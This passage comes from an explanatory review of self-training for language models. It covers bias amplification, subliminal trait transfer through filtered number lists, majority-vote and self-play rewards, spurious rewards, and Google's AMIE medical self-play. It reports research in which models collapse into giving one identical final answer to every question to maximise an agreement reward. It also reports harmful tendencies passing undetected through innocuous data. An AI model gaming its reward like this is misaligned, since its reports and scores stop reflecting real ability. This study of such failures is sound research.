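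Experts also graded the final proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. This is among the best evidence that a model can learn to judge work without an answer key. But the verifier first learned from expert grades, so the result doesn't show that a model could have reached the same accuracy without them.

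### Do biases grow from round to round?

The generous meta-judge shows that a bias can grow quickly. Bias also grew in Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, where the gap between the model's scores and human scores widened as the model revised its work. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a political bias grew as GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own political articles. It also cites a proof that, for an idealised learner, repeated training must strengthen any bias the learner starts with.

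The researchers' own experiments mostly found that traits were not amplified over repeated rounds of training. They gave models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a superstitious belief in luck. They then trained each new version on text from the previous one. A trait counted as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points higher on a 100-point scale than in the first trained model.

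When models imitated their predecessors' text, traits usually persisted or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents amplified a trait. In chat training, the belief in luck grew in a run that began with 24 examples but almost disappeared in one that began with 26. Ten repeats of a run that had amplified this belief changed only the random choices in later rounds, and none amplified it again. For flattery, five of ten repeats did. Strong amplification also tended to ruin the model, and the one with the strongest belief in luck ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

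Roe and colleagues got a different result with preference training, in which they marked the latest model's answers as better and the original model's as worse in each round. When training continued from the latest weights, traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the answers stayed fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights.

The difference makes sense because a model that perfectly imitates the last one has the same amount of the trait. Training that favours the latest model over the original pushes the trait further in the same direction each time. Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding both continue from the latest weights, which is riskier, but both answers in their pairs come from the current model, so a trait would grow only if the judge favoured it. Roe and colleagues built a constant preference into the training data, so their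 experiment shows what such a preference can do, but not how often real judges have one.

The experiments used small training sets, and GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from only 12 questions. These results are good evidence that a bias doesn't always grow when a model trains on its own text, but they don't show what happens in larger training runs. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) also reports that rewarding a model for answers it was confident in did not amplify safety-related biases.

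### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait that doesn't grow can still survive when a judge removes every visible sign of it from the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies also passed through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

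A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose two models begin with the same weights, and one of them, the teacher, acquires a trait through a small change Δ in its weights. On any input, its output then differs from the other model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the other model, the student, takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

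Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so the step can't move the student opposite to the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student closer to the teacher. This holds whether the input is about owls or numbers. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small step. With different starting weights, the student has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

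Filtering by content fails because no particular number carries the trait. The information is in small shifts in probability across many ordinary-looking outputs, and those shifts have a particular effect on a model with the same weights. A judge that reads one example at a time won't find anything to filter out. Self-training is especially vulnerable because the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it usually share their starting weights. A student from a different model family would mostly avoid the effect, but the data would no longer be self-generated.

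### Who graded the finished model?

The most common weakness in these experiments is that a language model also evaluates the trained model. If the evaluator has the same biases as the judge used in training, it will score the effects of those biases as improvement.

Suppose training makes answers longer but no better. If the trained model's answer is longer in 90% of comparisons and the evaluator picks the longer answer 70% of the time, the trained model wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, of comparisons. A different evaluator helps only if it doesn't share the bias, and the tests by Fein and colleagues suggest that such biases are common.

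| Experiment | Outside information in training | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Human principles, prompts and helpfulness labels | Crowdworkers |
| Yuan and colleagues | Human answers and rankings at the start | GPT-4, answer keys, and the researchers on 50 prompts |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Human rankings at the start | GPT-4 |
| Tang and colleagues | Known answers, used to choose reference solutions | Answer keys and human-labelled errors |
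| Bao and colleagues | Known answers and a larger model's critiques | Answer keys |
| Shao and colleagues | Expert grades, except in the last two rounds | Experts, and the system's own verifier |

Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2 during training to choose which saved version of the model to keep, so another outside model had some influence on the result. The conflict is more direct in DeepSeekMath-V2, where Shao and colleagues used their final verifier to grade their system against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of their own problems. Unlike the other two models, their proof writer had been trained to score well with this kind of verifier, so the expert grades on public competitions are much better evidence.

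Training a model on its own preferences can have mixed effects on its accuracy, as measured against answer keys. Van Niekerk and colleagues used a reward model to train a Qwen model to prefer its more confident answers. Its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 58.6% on GSM8K but fell from 79.4% to 78.1% on an easier arithmetic test. When they trained directly on the preference pairs instead, accuracy fell on both tests. Both versions based the preferences on the model's confidence, so even a fixed set of self-made labels can help or hurt depending on how the developer uses it.

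The most direct remedy for free-form answers is a blind comparison by people who had no part in the training. With 200 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish a true 66% win rate from no improvement. The raters would still need instructions about length and, for medical or legal answers, the expertise to recognise a confidently stated mistake.

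## Training experiments in which a model sets its own problems or trusts its own majority answer

Researchers can hide the answers to mathematics problems from a model during training, then use them to measure how many of the model's self-made labels were wrong. This is much harder with essays and conversations. In some experiments, the label is the model's most common answer to an existing problem. In others, the model writes the problems too.

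### When a majority vote helps

The model answers a question several times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the model votes 11 times, each vote being right with probability p. By the standard formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(11, k) p^k (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed over k = 6 to 11

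where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes from 11. If the model is right 60% of the time, its majority is right 75% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, its majority is right only 25% of the time. The same rule therefore corrects errors on the first question and entrenches them on the second. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds, half of the labels would be right, which is no better than taking single answers.

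Repeated training widens the gap in accuracy between the two questions. If the next model gave the right answer 75% of the time on the first question and 25% on the second, its majority answer would be right 97% of the time on the first and 3% on the second. Extra votes don't help with the second question either, since with 101 votes instead of 11, the original model's majority answer would be right only 2% of the time.

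Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so the right answer can win with far less than half of the votes if the other votes are spread among them. It loses when a single wrong answer gets more votes, for example because the model usually misses the same special case.

### Training on test questions without the answers

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for matching its own most common answer. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the correct answers. It writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for each one that matches the label and 0 for the rest.

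Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. On MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH test, it improved from 46.7% to 83.4%, and its progress closely followed that of a model trained on the true answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. On graduate-level science questions, the changes were much smaller, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse.

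Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 32.5% of those at the second-hardest level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its answers to them averaged 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on hard ones is probably rambling or failing to state its answer properly, and a reward for agreement discourages both.

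At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority-vote labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong label still gives a correct reward. For example, if 5 of 100 attempts at a problem are right, 17 share one wrong answer and 78 give scattered wrong answers, the vote picks the wrong label. The 78 scattered answers still get a reward of 0, as they would with the true label, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

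This explains the high figure, but it is weak evidence that the rewards are reliable. Like a judge's raw agreement with people, the average doesn't show how often right answers are accepted. In the example, the reward accepts 17 of 95 wrong answers and none of the five right ones, so f is 18% and t is zero. Training on that problem pushes the model towards the most common wrong answer. The improvement has to come from problems where the vote was right, and from skills that carry over between problems. Because TTRL votes again throughout training, such skills can also turn a wrong majority into a right one.

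### How a model learns to agree with itself

With enough votes, the average reward is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. It reaches its maximum when every attempt gives the same answer, right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this reward the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, which is another case of sharpening. A model that trains on thousands of questions can also take a shortcut by giving the same answer to all of them.

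Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw both the gains and the shortcut. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on one set of problems and tested it on others. The model's accuracy peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the three training sets, this peak matched the peak from training with true answers.

On the third and hardest set, about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Training for more than two passes through the easier MATH problems led to a similar collapse.

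In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model was asked how much sugar a solution needs. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's other attempts had ended in 0 too. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. The model's answers on AIME 2024 came to agree with each other much faster when it was trained on majority votes than on true labels, without a matching rise in accuracy.

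Shafayat and colleagues found that several changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find with true answers to just 1% of the problems.
- They took the majority answers of the original model and kept those labels fixed. Training stayed stable and did about as well as the version that voted again at every step.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. Choosing them by how often the model agreed with itself worked, so this needed no true answers.

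The test with fixed labels is the most informative of these, because the labels contained all the original model's voting errors and training on them still caused no collapse. The collapse therefore came from letting the model change the labels it was trained to match, not from wrong labels alone.

### Rewarding the model's own confidence

Other methods skip the vote and reward the model's confidence. The reward may be the probability the model gives its own answer, or low entropy, which means that the model concentrates its probability on few options. A model that splits its probability 60–40 between two answers has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and one that splits it 90–10 has 0.47 bits. The 90–10 split earns a higher reward whether or not the likelier answer is correct, so this reward can reinforce a common mistake, just as voting can.

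*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that a model can reach low entropy with poor solutions. It recommends using entropy to stabilise training while a real check still supplies the reward. Van Niekerk and colleagues got mixed results from confidence-based training, which is consistent with the warning.

Newer methods combine confidence with voting. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes RESTRAIN, which spreads credit over several answers and penalises responses in which the model has little confidence. The paper's own method accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong. It also marks some answers as wrong, which narrows the options without choosing one. These rules can remove doubtful labels, but they would all miss a mistake that the model makes consistently and confidently.

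### What checks a problem that the model wrote?

When the model also writes the problems, no answer key exists. The best-known designs differ mainly in what replaces it.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python instead of the model's own judgement to determine the correct answers. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model must then work out one of the three from the other two, such as the output from the program and input. Its reward for writing a problem is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never succeeds, which encourages hard but solvable problems. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across coding and mathematics tests. The labels are as reliable as Python, but the method can only label questions about programs.

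Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, relied on majority votes. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers each one ten times. If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

1 − 2|a − 1/2|

This is highest when half of the answers agree. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven of its ten answers agreed. These problems are meant to be at the edge of the Solver's ability, but they are also the ones where a vote is least trustworthy. Ambiguous or impossible problems can also split the vote.

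As expected, the labels became less accurate. The table shows results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 42.6 on mathematics tests before training. In the last two columns, one model played both roles.

| Round | Labels right, according to GPT-4o | Labels right, according to Gemini | Mathematics score | Labels right, one model | Mathematics score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
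| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 | 63% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 | 47% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 | 33% | 45.6 |
| 4 | not measured | 42% | 46.5 | 34% | 43.9 |

The exact levels are uncertain, because another model supplied the "true" answers and GPT-4o and Gemini differed by 14 points in the third round. But the decline is too large and steady to be chance. Huang acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* that the decline is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

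More surprisingly, the labels' accuracy hardly predicts the scores. The two-model version kept improving while its share of correct labels fell from 71% to 49%. The scores of a model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct. The single model stayed above its starting score with a third of its labels correct. Huang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a labelled set of mathematics problems, and it averaged 50.6 over seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.9 when trained with R-Zero's faulty labels. Either the training tolerates many wrong labels or much of the gain doesn't depend on the labels.

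Most of the gain also came in the first round. On a fixed set of 200 first-round problems, the Solver improved from 48% to 59% after one round and to 61% after three.

### Taking the answer from a document

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write and solve problems, but gives it information as the writer that it lacks as the solver. As Challenger, the model reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. As Reasoner, it answers the question without seeing the passage, and a program compares its answer with the one from the document.

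*SPICE* gives examples of questions the Challenger wrote from the same document. Early in training, it wrote a question about the Moon's diameter. Later it wrote a problem about an alien moon, the same size as ours, that exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. The problem gave the moon's distance, and the task was to find the star's distance. Since the Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon, the star must be about 400 times as far away as the alien moon.

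The later question also shows the limits of the check. The document can supply a correct number, but the Challenger still has to write a question that the number answers. If the Challenger reasons incorrectly, the reward will favour the wrong answer. The document itself may also be wrong.

SPICE raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score across 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8% to 44.9%. R-Zero raised it to 39.5% and Absolute Zero to 40.7%. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. This suggests that the documents helped, though they may have made the questions more varied as well as the answers more accurate.

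Training on exact labels didn't always produce higher scores. Huang and colleagues reported that, with the same Qwen3 model, R-Zero scored 49.9 on mathematics and Absolute Zero scored 46.4. R-Zero trains directly on mathematics, while Absolute Zero trains on programs, so the subject of the problems may matter as much as the accuracy of the labels.

### Planting mistakes for a critic to find

In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used self-play to train a critic. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model slips a mistake into a correct solution, and another copy tries to spot it. To check that the altered step is a mistake, a third model finishes the solution several times from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the third model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. Both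 copies first learned from human labels of right and wrong steps, with GPT-4's help.

Over two rounds, the critic's average accuracy on ProcessBench, a test with human-marked steps, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Matching the critic with an opponent of similar strength was important, since accuracy fell to 72.0% when the second round used an opponent that fooled the critic only 13% of the time.

A critic with higher average accuracy can be a worse filter for training data. On a different set of human-marked steps, the first-round critic accepted 59.4% of right steps and 13.9% of wrong ones, while the second-round critic accepted 74.8% and 23.1%. The second is more accurate on average, at 75.8% against 72.8%. But filtering multiplies the odds that a step is right by t/f, the ratio of these two acceptance rates, which is 4.3 for the first critic and 3.2 for the second. A developer with plenty of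 candidate solutions might therefore prefer the first, stricter critic.

| Method | What checks the answer | Length of training | Label accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Majority of 64 answers | 80 passes through AIME 2024 | 37% at the start | 12.9% to 40.2% on the same problems |
| Shafayat and colleagues' method | Majority of 32 answers | Continuous | Almost all wrong after collapse | Large gain, then collapse on the hardest set |
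| Absolute Zero | Python runs the program | Continuous | Exact for valid programs | Gain of 10.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter coding model |
| R-Zero | Majority of 10 answers | 4 rounds | 71% falling to 42% | Peak in round 3, then decline |
| SPICE | Answer taken from a hidden document | 640 steps | Depends on the document and the question | 35.8% to 44.9% for a small Qwen3 model |
| Self-Play Critic | A solver's success with and without the planted mistake | 2 rounds | Only clear-cut mistakes count | 70.8% to 77.7% at spotting mistakes |

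Many of the 2026 follow-ups bring in outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before the vote is decided, so a popular wrong answer can lose. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) has a model write word problems that a program can check, which extends program-checked self-play to ordinary language. *Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments* has the model write interactive environments and solve tasks in them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (late 2025) keeps R-Zero's voting but shows the Challenger human-written examples and mixes human-written problems into the training set.

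*MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a self-play system for questions about images, trained without outside data, was still improving in its fifth round. The system improved for longer than R-Zero did, but its performance could still decline in later rounds. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable. The paper uses the vote's reliability on each question as a sign of how much the label might change if the answers were sampled again.

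### Random rewards also raised the scores

In all of these papers, a higher test score counts as evidence that the training signal was good. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about whether an answer was right.

| What the reward favoured | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
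| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority answers | 27.1 |
| True answers, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random choice | 21.4 |
| Correct format | 13.8 |

Majority voting gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards did. Rewarding incorrect answers produced nearly the same gain as majority voting, so the 27.1-point gain doesn't show that most of the majority labels were right.

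The effect depends on what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code to work through problems, and it is more accurate when it does, even though it can't run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with such code from about 65% to over 90%.

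*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a rule in the training method that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. Suppose an update can raise or lower a probability by at most 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit of 108%, but it can reach the lower limit of 72%. Clipping therefore restrains only decreases for words that are already very likely. Even when random rewards push equally in both directions, the result can be a small net push towards the model's existing habits.

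Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen, the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the older test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text for 54.6% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

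But contamination may not be the whole explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, another re-examination found gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family. It found that the clipping effect was too small to cause these gains and suggested that they depended on the strength of the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when models were trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first. The instruction can prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

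The model's score before training may also be misleadingly low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many reported gains from reinforcement learning, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, look smaller against a properly measured baseline. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% without any training.

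TTRL's large gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B are weak evidence that its labels helped, because the same model also improved with random rewards. Its 15-point gain on MATH-500 with Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence, because random rewards have done little for Llama models. SPICE raised scores by 10.5 and 11.9 points with two models descended from Llama, while R-Zero's own tests with models of the same line showed gains of only two to three points in mathematics. Absolute Zero's labels are correct, but that doesn't prove that they caused its improvement. A stronger test would repeat each method with the labels shuffled among the same problems and measure the results on problems written after the starting model was trained.

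### What happened to variety

R-Zero needed an explicit rule to keep its problems varied. The Challenger lost reward when many problems in a batch had similar wording. Without this penalty, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8, and the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 28.7. But the penalty could miss rephrased copies of one problem.

Variety among the answers also matters, because a wrong vote can be corrected only while the right answer still appears. In the two-choice example, the model that started at 40% accuracy would almost certainly give at least one right answer in ten attempts. After its accuracy fell to 3%, the chance would be only about one in four. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises voting for keeping only the winning answer and discarding the information in the others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models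 beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard called TTRL-Guard, which is meant to detect when right answers are disappearing from the votes and intervene before a wrong majority takes over.

TTRL's rising scores don't rule out such losses. When Shafayat and colleagues used their method in the same way on AIME 2024, accuracy stayed high, but the model's attempts at nearly every problem ended up agreeing on one answer. Once all attempts at a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so training no longer favors one over another. If the agreed answer is wrong, further voting on that problem can't correct it.

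## The medical system AMIE, which played doctor, patient and critic

A simulated medical consultation can have a known correct answer, as a mathematics problem does, if the developer chooses the disease before the conversation starts. Google relied on this to train AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model that interviews patients by text chat, suggests diagnoses and proposes treatment. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes how AMIE played patient, doctor and critic in the conversations that trained its next version.

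Tu and colleagues already had 98,919 transcripts of real consultations in the United States, but these covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. The transcripts also contained slang, sarcasm, interruptions and ungrammatical speech, which the researchers regarded as noise. Simulated conversations were cleaner and covered far more diseases.

### From the name of a disease to a training example

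Each simulated consultation began with a condition from one of three published lists. Suppose the condition is gout.

1. A search engine retrieved 60 passages about gout, 20 each on the people who get it, its symptoms and its treatment. PaLM 2, the general model from which Google built AMIE, removed the irrelevant ones. AMIE then wrote case descriptions that fitted the remaining passages, each with the patient's background, symptoms, questions, diagnosis and treatment plan.
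2. AMIE played the patient with the case in its prompt and instructions to answer honestly. It also played the doctor, with no information about the patient and instructions to ask at most two questions at a time. As moderator, it decided when the conversation was over.
3. As critic, AMIE received the case and the true diagnosis. It gave the doctor feedback on its manner, questions, diagnoses and treatment.
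4. The doctor used the feedback in a new consultation with the patient. There were two such rounds of critique.
5. The researchers discarded dialogues in which the doctor had missed the diagnosis and fine-tuned AMIE on the rest. The new version then generated the next set.

Each iteration produced 11,686 dialogues about 5,230 conditions, with four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones. Less common conditions were therefore the subject of 79% of the dialogues, which should help counter the loss of rare cases that repeated retraining can cause.

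The first round of fine-tuning used only existing data, including real transcripts, medical exam questions and a few expert-written answers and summaries. Later rounds added the simulated dialogues. The training set contained 89,027 real conversations, more than seven for each simulated one, although these counts don't measure how much weight each kind had in training. AMIE's training was far from a closed loop, because the real conversations, web passages and known diagnoses all came from outside the model.

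### What the known diagnosis could check

The outside information covered some parts of a consultation much better than others.

| Part of the consultation | What the check relied on | Did it come from outside AMIE? |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis | The disease chosen in advance | Yes |
| Symptoms and history | Web passages behind the case description | Partly |
| Treatment | The plan in the case description, based on web passages | Partly |
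| Alternative diagnoses | The critic's own inference | No |
| Empathy and professionalism | The critic's judgement, using criteria from clinicians | Only the criteria |

Even the check on the main diagnosis is less reliable than the result of a game of Go, because AMIE wrote the symptoms that it later interpreted. Suppose AMIE wrongly associates a disease with a certain rash, and the web passages don't correct it. AMIE will put the rash in the case, report it as the patient and recognise it as the doctor. The dialogue will pass the filter because the diagnosis matches, and the next version will learn the false association. The questions that SPICE wrote from documents had a similar weakness.

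The critic's advice could also reveal the diagnosis. One of the critic's criteria was whether the doctor's questions led towards the true diagnosis. After a consultation that missed gout, it might advise the doctor to ask about sudden pain in the big toe, and the doctor might then name gout next time. The improved dialogue could still be useful for training, because the question is good. But a correct diagnosis after such advice is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than one the doctor reached alone.

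Discarding failed dialogues may also remove the diseases that AMIE diagnoses least accurately. If it diagnosed a rare disease correctly in one dialogue out of five, there would be a 64% chance that both dialogues about that disease failed, leaving the disease out of that round's simulated data.

A program can't compare the two diagnoses letter by letter, because "COPD" and "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" mean the same thing. To match diagnoses in its evaluation, the team used Med-PaLM 2, another medical model built from PaLM 2. *Peer Review File, Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2025), which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies published by *Nature*, gives a kappa of 0.56 between this method and specialists, which is only moderate agreement. If the training filter made similar errors, it would have kept some wrong diagnoses and discarded some right ones.

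Alternative diagnoses had no answer key. They matter because a doctor who suspects gout also has to consider an infected joint, which needs urgent treatment. When a referee asked how the critic knew which alternatives were likely, the researchers replied that it had to infer them from the case. They thought its inferences were generally reasonable because AMIE had shown high diagnostic accuracy in this and other work. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show which mistakes AMIE's doctor and critic roles share.

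### Did the critique improve the dialogues?

The most direct evidence for self-play is a comparison of 1,142 simulated dialogues before and after critique, in which AMIE rated the revised versions higher. On its own, this result is circular, because the same model wrote, criticised, revised and rated the dialogues. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, GPT-4's scores for its own work rose with revision, but human scores did not.

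The researchers defend the rating method by saying they had compared it with specialists' judgments. They used 159 pairs of consultations, each with one by AMIE and one by a human doctor on the same case. For four qualities, they measured how often the method agreed with the median of three specialists on which consultation was better, or whether the two were equally good.

| Quality | AMIE's rating method | An individual specialist | Chance, given the specialists' overall preferences |
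|---|---|---|---|
| Showing empathy | 76.1% | 73.0% | 58.9% |
| Addressing concerns | 69.2% | 70.0% | 54.5% |
| Maintaining the patient's welfare | 67.9% | 66.5% | 51.5% |
| Confirming the patient's understanding | 77.4% | 71.7% | 54.3% |

The method agreed with the specialists' median rating about as well as an individual specialist did, even though each specialist had the advantage of helping to set that median. But the specialists agreed only modestly with one another, and the method's agreement with the median was only about a third to a half of the way from chance to perfect, depending on the quality being rated.

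This is good evidence that AMIE's ratings were not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that the critique worked, because comparing AMIE with a human doctor differs from comparing two versions of an AMIE dialogue. The researchers expected that the actors could often have told AMIE from the doctors if asked, so the two conversations in a pair probably differed in obvious ways. The revised dialogues, by contrast, had changed in response to an AMIE critic that used similar criteria, so any feature that AMIE overrates could have become more common and raised the score. The four qualities also concern the doctor's manner, so rating them can't show whether the revised dialogues contained better medicine.

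Specialists could settle much of this by comparing a random sample of dialogues from before and after critique, without knowing which was which. A clear preference for the revised versions would show that critique had improved the data. To show that it also produced a better model, the researchers would have to train one model on each set and compare the two.

### Why the loop didn't "go off the rails"

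Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, called the self-play loop its most remarkable aspect. He noted that Go has definite winners and losers, but that researchers can't evaluate thousands of generated consultations as reliably. He had expected a system that depended on its own abilities for training to "go off the rails" and get worse.

The researchers replied that the known disease replaced a game's result, since it let them remove dialogues with a wrong diagnosis. The critic assessed qualities such as empathy using rules from clinicians on the team. The rating method had agreed well with specialists.

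Their explanation is plausible. Filtering improves data whenever it keeps a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and a check against a known diagnosis probably does this. But the reply included no comparison with a loop that lacked the filter, the critic or the real transcripts. The mixture contained so many real conversations that training might have remained stable even with a poor critic. The result therefore shows that this combination of data could produce a good system, but not which part kept it from getting worse.

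Szolovits also worried about how short the simulated conversations were, averaging 21 turns compared with 150 in the real transcripts. The researchers said this was because people exchange more short remarks in person than by text. They added that consultations between human doctors and actors in their study averaged 20 turns. But those consultations were limited to 20 minutes, so they are an imperfect guide to how long a real patient would spend typing.

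He was also concerned that the cases might exaggerate links between diseases and particular groups of people, as GPT-4's cases had in earlier research. The researchers said that web passages gave AMIE a wider range of patients to draw on than its memory would, but they left a full evaluation of bias to future work.

### The comparison with 20 doctors

Tu and colleagues tested the finished system in a randomised study with patient actors. In the original version, the actors worked through 149 cases from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each case, an actor consulted AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, in random order, and was not told which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 qualities, and the actors on 24 of 26.

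During peer review, the team added ten cases and increased the number of specialists rating each case from one to three. AMIE kept its lead in diagnostic accuracy. A referee pointed out that AMIE listed ten possible diagnoses while the doctors listed about five, which gave it more chances to include the right one. Cutting AMIE's list to the same length as the doctor's made little difference.

The comparison with doctors used blind ratings by people, so it is much stronger evidence about the finished system than AMIE's ratings of its own dialogues. Its main weakness is that the doctors had to use an unfamiliar text interface, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

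The study is much weaker as evidence for self-generated data. AMIE's success could have come from PaLM 2's existing knowledge, the real transcripts, the exam questions or the extra reasoning steps AMIE took before each reply. To measure what the simulated dialogues added, the study would have needed a version of AMIE trained without them.

Another experiment in the study suggests that AMIE's diagnostic advantage had little to do with how it questioned patients. When the researchers gave AMIE the doctors' conversations with patients, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own conversations. Szolovits concluded that AMIE's strength lay in interpreting information rather than gathering it. Self-play could have improved both skills, but practice conversations are most valuable for learning what to ask, and a model can also learn to interpret symptoms from textbooks and exam questions.

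### The patients whom the simulations left out

Another referee objected that actors don't represent patients who have difficulty reading, writing or giving a clear medical history. In response, the researchers simulated seven kinds of patient for each test case, including angry, talkative and worried patients and one with poor English. AMIE stayed fairly accurate with most of them, but its accuracy fell more with the patients with poor English. The referee recommended acceptance on condition that the paper include this result, and the researchers added it.

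AMIE's training may have contributed to the problem. The simulation was meant partly to avoid the ambiguous and ungrammatical speech in real transcripts, and its patients answered questions clearly and honestly. But the training mixture also included those transcripts, and the researchers didn't test whether adding more simulated patients with poor English would have helped. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because a model played these patients too.

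The same referee's main objection was that nearly all the test patients had a disease. Only three of the original 149 cases had no underlying disease. In primary care, the referee wrote, ruling out disease makes up well over 80% of the work of assessing new symptoms.

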